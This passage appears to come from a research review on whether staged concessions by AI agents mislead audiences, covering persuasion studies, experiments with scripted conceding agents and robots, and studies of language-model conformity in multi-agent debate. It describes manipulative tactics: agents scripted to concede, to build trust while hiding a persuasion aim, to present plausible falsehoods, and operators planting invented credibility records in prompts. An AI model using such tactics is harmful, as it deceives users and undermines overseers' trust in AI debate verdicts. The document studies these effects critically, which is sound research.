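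The difference in topics may explain the conflict. Fewer than one in five participants in the GM experiment considered the issue very or extremely important, and only 8% said they knew a lot about it. They had little reason to distrust Lynas, so his past could add little to his credibility. Unvaccinated adults in the pandemic had already heard and rejected many messages from supporters of vaccination, and a speaker who once shared their doubts is harder to dismiss as an outsider. This explanation would also fit the difference between more and less hesitant people in the 2023 experiment, but nobody has tested it by using the same messages with both kinds of topic.

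Chance may also explain some of the disagreement between experiments. An experiment needs about 1,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of r = 0.08, and the main analysis by Lyons and colleagues used 597 people divided among three videos. Experiments of that size can easily produce different results on whether a small effect works through credibility or argument strength. The vaccination experiments also compared two-sided conversion messages with one-sided ones, so they can't fully separate the effect of a speaker's change of mind from the effect of answering objections.

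The disagreement bears on whether a staged concession would mislead people. If a change of sides makes arguments seem stronger, it might do so by encouraging people to examine them. Lyons and colleagues favour this interpretation because people may think harder about a surprising message, such as an environmentalist's support for GM crops. O'Keefe reports that closer scrutiny increases the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. A staged concession to a weak argument could then backfire, because surprised readers would look more closely and notice that the answer about electricity doesn't give the prices.

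A concession might make an argument seem stronger without any extra scrutiny. A visitor who doesn't know whether the last answer was good may infer that it was because it convinced the objector. If the visitor then treats the concession as additional evidence, they count it twice. The danger is more direct if concessions persuade because the objector seems credible or similar to the visitor, since the operator decides how sceptical the objector appears and how much it resembles the visitor.

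### Why people believe reluctant and overheard speakers

Older research offers several reasons why a change of sides might make a speaker more believable. One is that the position goes against the speaker's interests. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, gave students an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

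Research reviewed by Lyons and colleagues found that politicians also gain credibility when they say something that appears to damage their own party, and that listeners of all political leanings tend to respond this way. Converts may lose friends, income or access when they break with their former allies, and most people dislike admitting mistakes. In Dutton's 1973 experiment on "maverick" speakers, those who had given up a comfortable position seemed more trustworthy and changed more opinions than those who repeated their organisation's line.

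Experience can also make a convert believable. Levine and Valle (1975), in *The Convert as a Credible Communicator*, found that people thought more highly of a reformed alcoholic who spoke against alcohol than of a lifelong teetotaller. Unlike the teetotaller, the reformed alcoholic knows about drinking from experience, and an audience may value that experience even if the speaker gives up nothing by talking about it.

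Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) proposed more generally, in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, that people infer why a speaker takes a position. A speaker may have a knowledge bias, meaning their background has given them a one-sided view of the facts, or a reporting bias, meaning they are unwilling to say what they think. In the experiment, participants read a political speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting company. The speaker seemed less biased and was more persuasive when his background or his audience had led readers to expect the opposite position. When neither bias can explain a speaker's position, the facts become a more likely explanation. This reasoning is an informal version of the Bayesian argument for taking converts seriously, and it fails in the same way when the audience is wrong about what the speaker would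 otherwise have said.

People may also trust a speaker who doesn't seem to be addressing them, since a speaker who doesn't know that anyone is listening has no reason to perform. In *The Effectiveness of "Overheard" Persuasive Communications*, Walster and Festinger (1962) let people listen to a conversation. Some listeners believed that the speakers knew they were there, and others believed that the speakers didn't. The conversation was more persuasive when the speakers seemed unaware of their audience, but mainly for listeners with a personal stake in the topic. In *Ineffectiveness of "Overheard" Counterpropaganda*, Brock and Becker (1965) found no such advantage when the conversation opposed what the listeners already believed.

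Real converts don't automatically escape suspicion, though. In the GM experiment, Lyons and colleagues asked viewers how likely it was that Lynas's final opinion was "the result of manipulation by others". The average answer was almost exactly in the middle of the scale. They combined this question with two others, about how thoughtful he was and whether he had gathered new information. The combined score was no higher for the conversion videos than for the first one, within the margin of error, so his change of mind did not lead viewers to assume he had better motives.

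### When the convert is a second speaker

The research on answered objections applies most directly to a staged concession, because visitors to the heat pump website can read both the objections and the answers. On average, the answers should make the page slightly more persuasive than one that ignores the objections. The studies classify messages by whether they attempt an answer, not by how good the answer is. If the reply to an objection is vague, the objection may look unanswered until the objector's concession makes it look settled.

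The research on converts is harder to apply. Lynas described a change that had happened years earlier, and his viewers had to take his word for the cause. Visitors to the website see the argument that supposedly changed the objector's mind and can judge whether it would have changed theirs. This gives them some protection against a clumsy performance, because a committed sceptic who gives in to a weak reply looks odd. But it may also make a skilful performance more convincing than a reported conversion, because visitors feel they witnessed the cause as well as the result. A second speaker also adds social influence, since people tend to move towards a view that others in the conversation share, even when those others are AI agents.

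An AI objector on a website has little to lose by changing sides. Lynas had a public record as an activist and former allies who could turn against him, but the AI has neither. In an oversight debate, a debater can lose reward by conceding, provided that the reward really does depend on winning. A judge who has read about reluctant witnesses may assume that the AI has something to lose in both settings, although this is true only in the second.

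The conversation also gets little of the persuasive advantage of an overheard one, because it is published on a website and plainly meant for an audience. The operator could still make it look private by presenting it as a log that two AI agents produced while doing some other job. If Brock and Becker were right, this would mainly help persuade visitors who already hoped to hear that the pump was cheaper.

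Similarity might carry over better. The objector in a staged exchange can voice the doubts that visitors are likely to have, as the vaccination converts did. It is uncertain whether people feel similar to an AI that shares their doubts, and the vaccination experiments can't answer this because they didn't use AI speakers.

The homeopathy experiments suggest a more specific risk for sceptical visitors. Participants first read studies that agreed with them and rated the research as trustworthy, then learned that the research as a whole contradicted them. A staged objector follows the same order when it first states the visitor's belief and later rejects it. Visitors might find that concession harder to dismiss if the website had asked them halfway through how reasonable the objector seemed. Without such a question there may be no effect, because the order made no significant difference to participants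 who hadn't rated the research along the way.

These experiments usually compare a one-sided message with a two-sided one. That comparison can't isolate the effect of a concession, because it changes whether the audience hears any objections. To measure what the concession adds, an experimenter would have to keep every objection and answer the same and change only how the objector responds at the end.

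## What people do when they watch an AI being persuaded

In several experiments, people have watched one machine persuade another. The experiment by Sasaki and Inaba is the closest to the conversation on the heat pump website. In it, an agent named Yuu voices doubts for two turns and then concedes. Sasaki and Inaba compared this with a version in which Yuu never conceded and a version without Yuu. How effective the concession looks depends heavily on which of the other two versions is the baseline.

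### An agent that gives in at turn three

Sasaki and Inaba recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and assigned 120 to each of four versions of the chat. Participants first reported how often they ate three meals a day and how much they thought about nutritional balance. The persuader then encouraged whichever of these habits they had rated low. Some participants talked only with the persuader, for five turns. The others were joined by Yuu, which either gave in at the third turn or held out. Everyone whose Yuu held out, and half of those whose Yuu gave in, first had what Sasaki and Inaba call an icebreaker, a five-turn chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning while the persuader was absent.

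Yuu was instructed to help the persuader persuade more effectively, both when it raised counterarguments and when it gave in. It was also told that its agreement need not be too enthusiastic, since it had just been arguing the other way. During the icebreaker, Yuu was supposed to win the participant's trust without revealing that persuasion would follow.

After the chat, participants rated the persuader's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The average rating was about 0.4 points higher when Yuu gave in than when it held out, whether or not an icebreaker came before the concession. Sasaki and Inaba also asked the questions about eating again and measured how far the answers had moved on a five-point scale. In chats with an icebreaker, attitudes moved 0.63 points further when Yuu gave in than when it held out.

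In their abstract, Sasaki and Inaba call these results a significant improvement, but they don't mention that neither group that saw Yuu give in differed significantly, on either measure, from the group that talked to the persuader alone. This table shows how far attitudes moved compared with that group. Sasaki and Inaba report the last figure directly. The other two can be calculated by subtraction, using the differences they report between versions.

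| What Yuu did | Attitude change compared with having no second agent | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in after an icebreaker | +0.27 | No |
| Gave in without an icebreaker | −0.16 | No |
| Held out after an icebreaker | −0.36 | Yes |

Adding a second agent therefore had its clearest effect when that agent kept disagreeing, which made persuasion harder. When Yuu gave in, it may have done little more than cancel the effect of its own objections. An operator who added a scripted sceptic to a page that had only an advocate couldn't count on persuading more visitors. The gain of 0.27 points after an icebreaker might still be real, because groups of 120 are too small to detect modest differences reliably.

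Another weakness is that some of the 0.63 points between giving in and holding out may come from extra objections, because a Yuu that held out kept expressing doubts for three more turns. To separate the effect of those objections from the effect of the concession, Yuu would have to stop raising objections at the same point in both versions and then say either that it now agreed or that it still didn't.

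Participants also rated how far they accepted the persuasion at each turn. In both versions where Yuu gave in, acceptance jumped between the second turn and the third, when Yuu agreed. Acceptance rose more gradually among people who talked to the persuader alone, and it did not rise significantly between those two turns among those who saw Yuu hold out. This is the experiment's best evidence that people respond to the moment of concession. But participants who heard Yuu's doubts accepted less in the first two turns than those who didn't, so the jump started from a low point.

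The timing of the ratings is also a problem, because participants made them after the chat, while rereading the messages and rating on the same kind of scale how far Yuu had accepted the persuasion. Before the chat, they had practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, using ten sample exchanges. People who have just learned to look for a change of mind may be more likely to notice one, and may remember their own opinion as having changed too.

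Among people who saw Yuu give in, the icebreaker, a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand, increased attitude change by 0.43 points but made no significant difference to how persuasive they found the persuader. This resembles the vaccination experiment, in which converts were more effective when the audience felt similar to them. The icebreaker result also suggests that people can't protect themselves just by asking how convincing the persuader was.

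### Agents that change sides one after another

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, had 127 people from Britain and the United States chat with three agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each person discussed a question of values, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and after each of four rounds of discussion.

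The agents took sides according to the participant's first answer. In the majority condition, all three opposed it throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed it and two supported it. The "diffusion" condition started the same way, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. As with Yuu, the software replaced each supporter's instructions at a fixed point, directing it to acknowledge its change of stance naturally and to refer to something the dissenter had said earlier.

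The conditions hardly differed on questions of values. On factual statements, a steady majority moved people more than a growing one. By the end, opinions had shifted 39 points on average, in either direction, in the majority condition and 24 in the diffusion condition. Confidence, however, rose more in the diffusion condition than in the minority condition, by about three quarters of a standard deviation (g ≈ 0.77), while neither differed significantly from the majority condition. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee suggest that gradual convergence can feel like accumulating evidence even if the information stays the same.

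The detailed results support this interpretation less than the final difference suggests. The table below shows the averages for factual statements after the second round, before any agent had changed sides, and after the fourth.

| Condition | Shift towards the opposing agents, round 2 | Shift, round 4 | Gain in confidence, round 2 | Gain, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10.1 | 16.2 | 15.3 | 22.4 |
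| Minority | 13.0 | 13.7 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Diffusion | −0.3 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 28.0 |

For the first two rounds, people in the minority and diffusion conditions had the same arrangement of agents, one against them and two for them. Confidence had already risen 10.6 points more in the diffusion group by then, but this gap was not statistically significant and was presumably due to chance, since the conditions had not yet differed. By the end the gap was 13.8 points, so the best estimate of the effect of the two switches is only about 3 points. After the third round, when just one agent had switched sides, the gap was about 7.5 points, smaller than before the switch. The third-round comparison is more relevant to a debate between two AI systems, where only one can concede to the other.

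People's opinions offer slightly better evidence that the switches mattered. Between the second and fourth rounds, people in the diffusion condition moved almost 9 points towards the opposing agents, while those in the minority condition moved less than 1. But Lee and Lee found no statistically significant change over time in the direction of people's opinions. By the last round, the diffusion group also faced three opponents instead of one and had heard more arguments against their answer, so even a real effect might not come from seeing an agent change sides.

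Participants who became more confident didn't necessarily become more confident in what the agents were arguing for. Of the 43 people in the diffusion condition, 8 moved consistently towards the opposing agents on the factual statement, 8 consistently strengthened their first answer, and 27 went back and forth. In the minority condition, 14 of 43 moved consistently towards the dissenter. Some of the extra confidence in the diffusion condition was probably in the participants' original answers, which two of the three agents had supported at first.

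Participants' comments show that an agent's change of side can work as a signal. "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something," one wrote. Another found the sudden shift confusing and went along with it in public without being fully convinced. Unexplained switches made some participants suspect that the agents were just following one another or that someone had orchestrated the switches, and these participants became more resistant. Lee and Lee had in fact scripted every switch. The papers don't report how many people were suspicious, so we can't tell from the comments how often a staged concession would fail in this way. Lee and Lee propose changes to the interface, including a short record of why an agent changed its stance.

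The agents also lost some credibility. On factual statements, participants rated the agents' competence at 4.3 out of 7 in the diffusion condition and 5.5 in the minority condition, and their predictability at 4.6 and 5.8. Mark Lynas seemed no less credible as a convert, but he had changed his mind years earlier, whereas these agents reversed themselves within minutes. An operator may face a trade-off, because a concession quick enough to fit in a short conversation can make the convert look unreliable.

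People who enjoy demanding thought gained less confidence across the whole experiment, by about 3.7 points for each standard deviation higher they scored on a questionnaire measuring that trait. The researchers also measured susceptibility to the influence of others, but it didn't predict changes in confidence or opinion.

### Robots and animated characters

Researchers studied persuasion between machines before language models could argue convincingly. Sasaki and Inaba describe a 2019 experiment by Kaneko and colleagues in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent than when the robot tried to persuade them directly.

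*Is Two Better than One?* (Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues, 2018) found a similar advantage with animated characters who recommended films. The researchers invented the films so that nobody could have seen them, and wrote six arguments for each recommendation. Sometimes one character gave all six to the participant, and sometimes two characters gave three each. In another version, one character addressed the arguments to a second, who listened and appeared to be persuaded. Participants preferred the characters that spoke to them directly, trusted them more and described them as more persuasive. But the measured persuasive effect was greatest among those who had watched one character persuade another.

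If this result holds more widely, asking people how much a conversation influenced them is a poor way to measure its influence. The advantage may be a form of the overheard effect. It is weaker evidence about concessions because the second character never raised an objection, so its conversion might have added no more than an attentive listener would have.

In *Effects of Demonstrating Consensus Between Robots to Change User's Opinion*, Sakai, Mitsuda and colleagues (2024) tested how watching two robots reach agreement affects people. The participants first stated their own opinion and then saw the robots agree, which, according to Sasaki and Inaba, influenced how confident the participants were.

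None of these experiments compares a robot that changes its mind with one that held the same opinion all along. *How Does Exposure to Changing Opinions or Reaffirmation Opinions Influence the Thoughts* (2022) makes that comparison in an online experiment with 244 people in Japan. Each watched one of four videos in which two small humanoid robots discussed whether the country's first COVID-19 state of emergency had been a good decision. All the videos contained the same facts: the declaration came late, deaths were high and some companies went bankrupt, but people stayed at home and infections were low compared with other countries.

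In two of the videos, the robot on the left changed its mind at the end, once from good to bad and once from bad to good. In the others, both robots held the same opinion throughout. Viewers' opinions tended to follow the left robot's final verdict, and it made no significant difference whether the robot had held that verdict from the start or had just been persuaded.

The change of mind did affect trust, but only when the verdict was negative. Viewers found the robots' coverage less trustworthy when the left robot had thought the declaration was bad all along than in any other video, including the one where it changed its mind and adopted that view. Someone with an unwelcome message might therefore use a concession to appear fair, even if the concession didn't persuade more people.

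Only about 60 people watched each video, so the experiment could have missed a small persuasive effect. The videos with the same verdict also ended on the same argument, and viewers may have been responding to that argument rather than to the robot. Still, the result fits well with the one for Yuu. People who saw Yuu give in had markedly different attitudes from people who saw it hold out, but people who saw a robot give in didn't differ detectably from people who saw two robots agree from the start. Both results would make sense if audiences mainly notice whether the speakers end up agreeing and care less about how they got there.

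### Agreement without a change of mind

AI advisers that agree with one another can shift people's opinions even when none of them changes sides. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents. The agents shared a single opinion on each issue, and the researchers kept the content of the discussion the same regardless of the number of agents. Groups of agents shifted opinions more than a single agent did and made participants feel more pressure to agree. Younger participants were more susceptible.

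Going from three agents to five brought no further gain, and with five, more participants rejected the arguments and moved away from the agents' position. Sasaki and Inaba cite an earlier experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues in which adding one-sided persuaders made people feel alienated and persuaded fewer of them. But there may be no fixed number beyond which adding agents has no effect. *Do the Number of Robots and Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect* (2019) reports that people's conformity to incorrect answers differed significantly between groups of six robots and groups of two or four.

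A concession in a two-sided debate leaves only two voices in agreement, fewer than in the smallest group that Song and colleagues tested. It may sway people more by depriving doubters of an ally than by the number of voices in agreement. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give obviously wrong answers. As Lee and Lee recount, they followed the majority in about a third of the trials, but the pressure to conform weakened if even one other person disagreed with the majority. The stubborn Yuu may have helped doubtful participants in the same way. A visitor who shares the objector's doubts about heat pumps loses that ally when the objector gives in.

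Agreement can also be good evidence, so people who respond to it aren't necessarily making a mistake. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 participants prediction tasks with known answers: whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants made a first prediction, read the advice of one, three or five AI systems, and then decided. Each AI system was right in exactly 70% of the test cases.

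Suppose a participant starts out at 50%. A single adviser's answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and should raise the participant's confidence in it to 70%. If three advisers agree and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

(0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their agreement justifies about 93% confidence. But the advisers in the experiment were small prediction models built from the same 500 training cases, so they probably tended to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes had been identical, their agreement would have justified only 70% confidence. Participants had no way of knowing what level of confidence between 70% and 93% was right.

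Participants made better decisions with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. When the advisers strongly agreed, participants relied on them too much, while a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. When the advisers disagreed widely, participants became confused and made poorer use of the advice. Overreliance is distinct from over-trust, but unanimous advisers with shared errors could easily produce both.

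An AI that agrees with people can also harm their decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI teammates. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and then made a final choice. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer and the other suggested the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias and found that highly skilled teams were especially susceptible.

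A concession could therefore sometimes improve an audience's judgment. A visitor who wrongly believes that the gas boiler is cheaper may cling to that belief while one AI system defends it, then examine the evidence more fairly once that system concedes. The same process would mislead a visitor whose doubts were correct. Which of these happens more often depends on whether objectors tend to concede to true claims or to false ones.

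### What is known about over-trust

None of these experiments varies both whether a concession is staged and whether the conclusion is true, so they cannot show how much over-trust a staged concession causes. The table compares the designs.

| Experiment | Change of mind | Main comparison | Truth of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and Inaba | Scripted | An agent that holds out, or no second agent | Always sound advice |
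| Lee and Lee | Scripted | A steady majority or a steady minority | Varied, but not reported separately |
| *How Does Exposure to Changing Opinions or Reaffirmation Opinions Influence the Thoughts* | Scripted | A robot that keeps its opinion | No agreed answer |
| Kantharaju and colleagues | Scripted, without objections | Characters that address the viewer | A matter of taste |
| Song and colleagues | None | One agent or several | No agreed answer |
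| Tsuchiya and Baba | None | Different levels of agreement | Varied |
| Gor and colleagues | None | The team's answer before and after advice | Varied |

The diffusion condition came closest. Half of Lee and Lee's factual statements were false, and the opposing agents argued against the participant's first answer, so some defended the truth and others a falsehood. Lee and Lee instructed any agent opposing a true statement to present a plausible falsehood as fact, such as wrong dates for Cleopatra. They could therefore have compared people led towards the truth with people led away from it, but they don't report that comparison. With 43 people in this condition each judging one factual statement, the comparison could only have detected a large difference. There were also no genuine concessions to compare with the scripted ones.

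Experiments in which people judge AI debates check whether the verdicts are correct, but in designs like that of Michael and colleagues, the debaters have to keep defending opposite answers.

Any effect of these scripted concessions was still arguably unjustified. Yuu and the agents in Lee and Lee would have conceded to a false conclusion as readily as to a true one, so their concessions had a likelihood ratio of 1 and were not evidence for either. But it is hard to show that the concessions had an effect. Yuu's audience was no more persuaded, within the margin of error, than people who never met Yuu, and most of the extra confidence in the diffusion condition was there before any agent had switched. Sasaki and Inaba's questionnaires also didn't measure how sure participants were of a claim. The first asked what they usually ate and the second asked how they would like to eat, so the answers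 reflect good intentions.

A direct test would use many debates about claims with known answers. In some, the objector would concede freely, and in others the experimenter would script the concession. Participants would say how confident they were that each claim was true. They would be over-trusting if their average confidence after a concession exceeded the share of those claims that were true. Other participants would see the same debates without the final message, so the experimenter could measure how much of the excess came from the concession rather than from the earlier arguments.

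## Why language models change their answers when they talk to each other

Language models often change their answers for reasons that have little to do with the argument they have just read. Researchers study this in multi-agent debate, where several models answer the same question separately, read each other's answers and then answer again. Unlike the oversight method that is also called debate, it has no judge, and the group's answer is usually the majority answer. The models are free to switch, so these discussions produce many unstaged concessions, often on questions with known answers.

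### Changing an answer without hearing an argument

A language model asked the same question twice may give two different answers. If it read an opponent's argument in between, the change would look like a concession. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated this instability from the influence of other models. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of the disputed questions, each copy then answered again in three separate trials, starting from its first answer each time. It reconsidered alone in one trial, saw the other copies' answers in another, and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

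The agents changed 37% of their answers after reconsidering alone, 47% after seeing the other agents' answers and 51% after seeing their reasoning too. Many of the apparent concessions might therefore have happened anyway. Of the agents that switched after seeing the others' answers, 55% also switched when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer.

Hao and colleagues count a switch as "strict conformity" if the agent kept its first answer when it reconsidered alone, but adopted another agent's answer after seeing what the others had said. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In another 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when it saw only the others' answers, but switched when it also saw their reasoning. Of these cases, which look most like being convinced by an argument, 166 went from a right answer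 to a wrong one and 146 from wrong to right.

The 29.3% probably still includes some instability, because the researchers checked only once whether each agent would keep its answer alone. GPT-4o can give different answers to identical prompts even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. On a different set of science questions, the two answers differed in 22.4% of pairs of identical requests. Wording also affects how often GPT-4o changes its answers. It changed 8.8% of them when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

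Models also differ greatly in how stable their answers are. On the questions that divided its own copies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers after reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 48%, when it could see what the other agents had said. If a model changes its answers this often without being shown an objection, its concession is very weak evidence for the other side.

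The GPT-4o results also give a rough idea of how often these concessions helped or hurt accuracy. In the 960 cases of strict conformity, the new answer was right in 36%, the abandoned answer in 31%, and neither in 33%. Hao and colleagues also compared how often agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one with how often they switched from a wrong answer to a correct one that another agent had offered. They adjusted for how many other agents shared the first answer. After seeing only the other answers, agents made the harmful switch 24.4% of the time and the beneficial one 33.1% of the time.

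Dividing the second rate by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so a judge undecided between the two answers should be only about 58% confident in the answer the agent switched to after a concession. When the agents also saw the reasoning, the rates were 32.1% and 40.4%, a ratio of about 1.3. Both ratios are approximate because five agents can split among more than two answers.

### Giving in to other models

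Hussain and Nielbo measured deference more directly in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (2026). They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model first answered a question alone. If its answer was right, the researchers asked again and told it that one or more other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the model adopted that answer.

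| Questions | One other model | Four models in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| GPQA (difficult science, multiple choice) | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall, no options given) | 42.5% | 71.0% |

When four models agreed on a wrong answer, 84% to 89% of abandoned answers were replaced by that one, so instability can't explain most of these changes. The models also switched without much of an argument. Adding a one-line reason to the four models' claim raised the rate of these changes on MMLU only from 22.8% to 24.9%, and adding a statement of certainty lowered it to 18.6%.

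Text that merely resembles an argument can sway some models. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a wrong answer from one other agent, on 500 cases they had chosen because the model seemed susceptible. GPT-4o adopted the answer 65% of the time when the other agent only asserted that it was correct, and 78% when the agent added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem. A plausible but mistaken explanation raised this to 87%. The generic text had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adopted the wrong answer 24% of the time after a bare assertion, 12% after the generic text, and 37% after a plausible explanation.

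Models may defer because of their training. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes deference largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly and can discourage a model from disagreeing. But deferring is also reasonable when a model can't work out the answer itself. Hussain and Nielbo found that models gave in much more often in subjects where they were less accurate (r = −0.92 across 57 subjects). This can mislead onlookers, because if the objector on the heat pump website can't work out the running costs, its concession may show only that it couldn't check the advocate's answer.

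### Answers that come before the reasons

A model that concedes usually explains why, and readers tend to assume the explanation describes what changed its answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and requests that might be unsafe to answer. Three copies of the same model answered each question, then read each other's responses and answered again, for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, the copies had the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses. Any difference between the two conditions therefore comes from the other copies' messages, not from the extra rounds.

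In each round, an agent wrote out its reasoning and then gave a final answer. When an agent changed its answer, the researchers went back to the point where it had read its messages but had not yet written anything. They added the beginning of a final-answer line, which forced the model to choose immediately. The table shows how often this forced choice matched the answer the agent had given after reasoning.

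| Model | After reading other agents | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about two thirds of the cases where Qwen changed its answer after reading what other agents wrote, it would already have given the new answer before writing any explanation. Its written reasoning could not have caused those changes.

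Batra and colleagues ran two further checks on Qwen. Adding neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between discussion and reflection intact. Adding reasoning the model had written for a different question reduced the gap from 43 points to less than 5, mainly because the reflection figure rose from 22% to 48%, while the discussion figure fell only to 53%. The size of the gap therefore depends on how a researcher forces the answer, but the checks still supported the finding that about half or more of the changes came before any written reasoning.

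The content of the messages also influenced the agents. The researchers showed agents only part of another agent's message and measured the ratio of the probability of the other agent's answer to that of their own previous answer. For Qwen, a bare answer multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, while the reasoning without the final-answer line multiplied it by about 3.7. Some of the second effect may come from reasoning that gives the answer away.

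An argument can therefore change a model's answer as the model reads it, so the model then explains a choice it has already made. The explanation may still be correct, just as a person can see a point at once and put it into words later. But a reader can't tell from the transcript whether it is correct. If the objector writes that the figure of three units of heat for each unit of electricity changed its mind, that may be true, or something else in the prompt may have changed its answer.

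One such influence is how the prompt describes the other speaker. Batra and colleagues attributed the same message to either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and gave that speaker a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the ratio by about 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Changing the speaker from a member of the public to a professor made almost no difference in Qwen and Llama, but multiplied the ratio by 2.2 in Gemma. In all three models, a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a speaker with no description.

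It makes sense to trust a source with a good record, but these records were invented. An operator could get more concessions by writing in the objector's instructions that the advocate is highly reliable, without telling the objector to concede. Visitors who saw only the conversation wouldn't know about those instructions.

The models also gave more weight to text presented as their own. When the researchers told a model that another agent's response was its own earlier response, without changing the wording, the ratio rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Wang and Koch (2026) likewise found in *Beyond Sycophancy* that a moral view generally influenced models more when the prompt described it as their own previous judgment.

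### Conceding while keeping the original premise

An agent may also state a new answer while its internal computation still contains a key step towards the old one. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" To answer, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

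The researchers translated the models' internal activity into words at the moment the agents began their new answers. In three of the four models, the missing step, such as Spain, was clearly more prominent than an unrelated alternative, even in agents that gave in. In Llama it was barely detectable until the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. The results show that a model can compute a premise of the correct answer while stating a wrong answer. They don't prove that the agents secretly held on to their first answers, because, as Ni and Zou stress, a model can represent a fact without believing it.

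Hiding the agent's earlier answer also changed how often it gave in. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the group's wrong answer 89% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 8% when it was visible. Hiding the answer had the opposite effect on Llama, lowering its rate from 90% to 71%. The argument was the same in both cases, so a small change to the prompt, rather than the argument's quality, caused these differences.

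### Telling models that only accuracy counts

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, gave them two rounds of discussion, and tried to discourage needless agreement. Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

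The researchers then borrowed an idea from political science, where people give less partisan answers to factual questions if they can earn money for being right. In a new prompt, they told each agent to maximise its total payoff, with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Agents did not abandon significantly fewer correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. However, the payoff existed only in the prompt, and a model trained with real rewards for accuracy might behave differently.

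### Discussion also corrects errors

Agents are sometimes right to switch answers, and some of these discussions improved accuracy. On the questions that divided the GPT-4o agents, Hao and colleagues found that individual accuracy rose from 36.9% initially to 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the other agents' reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the agents' majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether they had reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning. Discussion corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

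Batra and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy over a simple vote on the agents' first answers by 1.2 percentage points in Qwen and Gemma. The 0.5-point gain in Llama was not statistically significant. Wynn and colleagues found that accuracy rose by up to 5.6 points for some groups but fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten on common-sense questions.

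Agreement can become less trustworthy even where accuracy improves. Batra and colleagues counted how often all three agents ended up with the same wrong answer. Compared with reflection, discussion raised this figure by 3.1 percentage points in Qwen, 3.6 in Gemma and 7.4 in Llama. When agents are wrong but disagree, an onlooker can tell that something may be amiss, and discussion often removes that warning.

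The agents mostly reached agreement by joining the larger side. Groups that started split two to one and became unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong, so the lone agent's change of answer was poor evidence that the other two were right.

Longer discussions left the agents' judgments almost completely dependent on one another. The researchers expressed this as the number of independent voters that the three agents were worth:

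effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions they initially disagreed on, the three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

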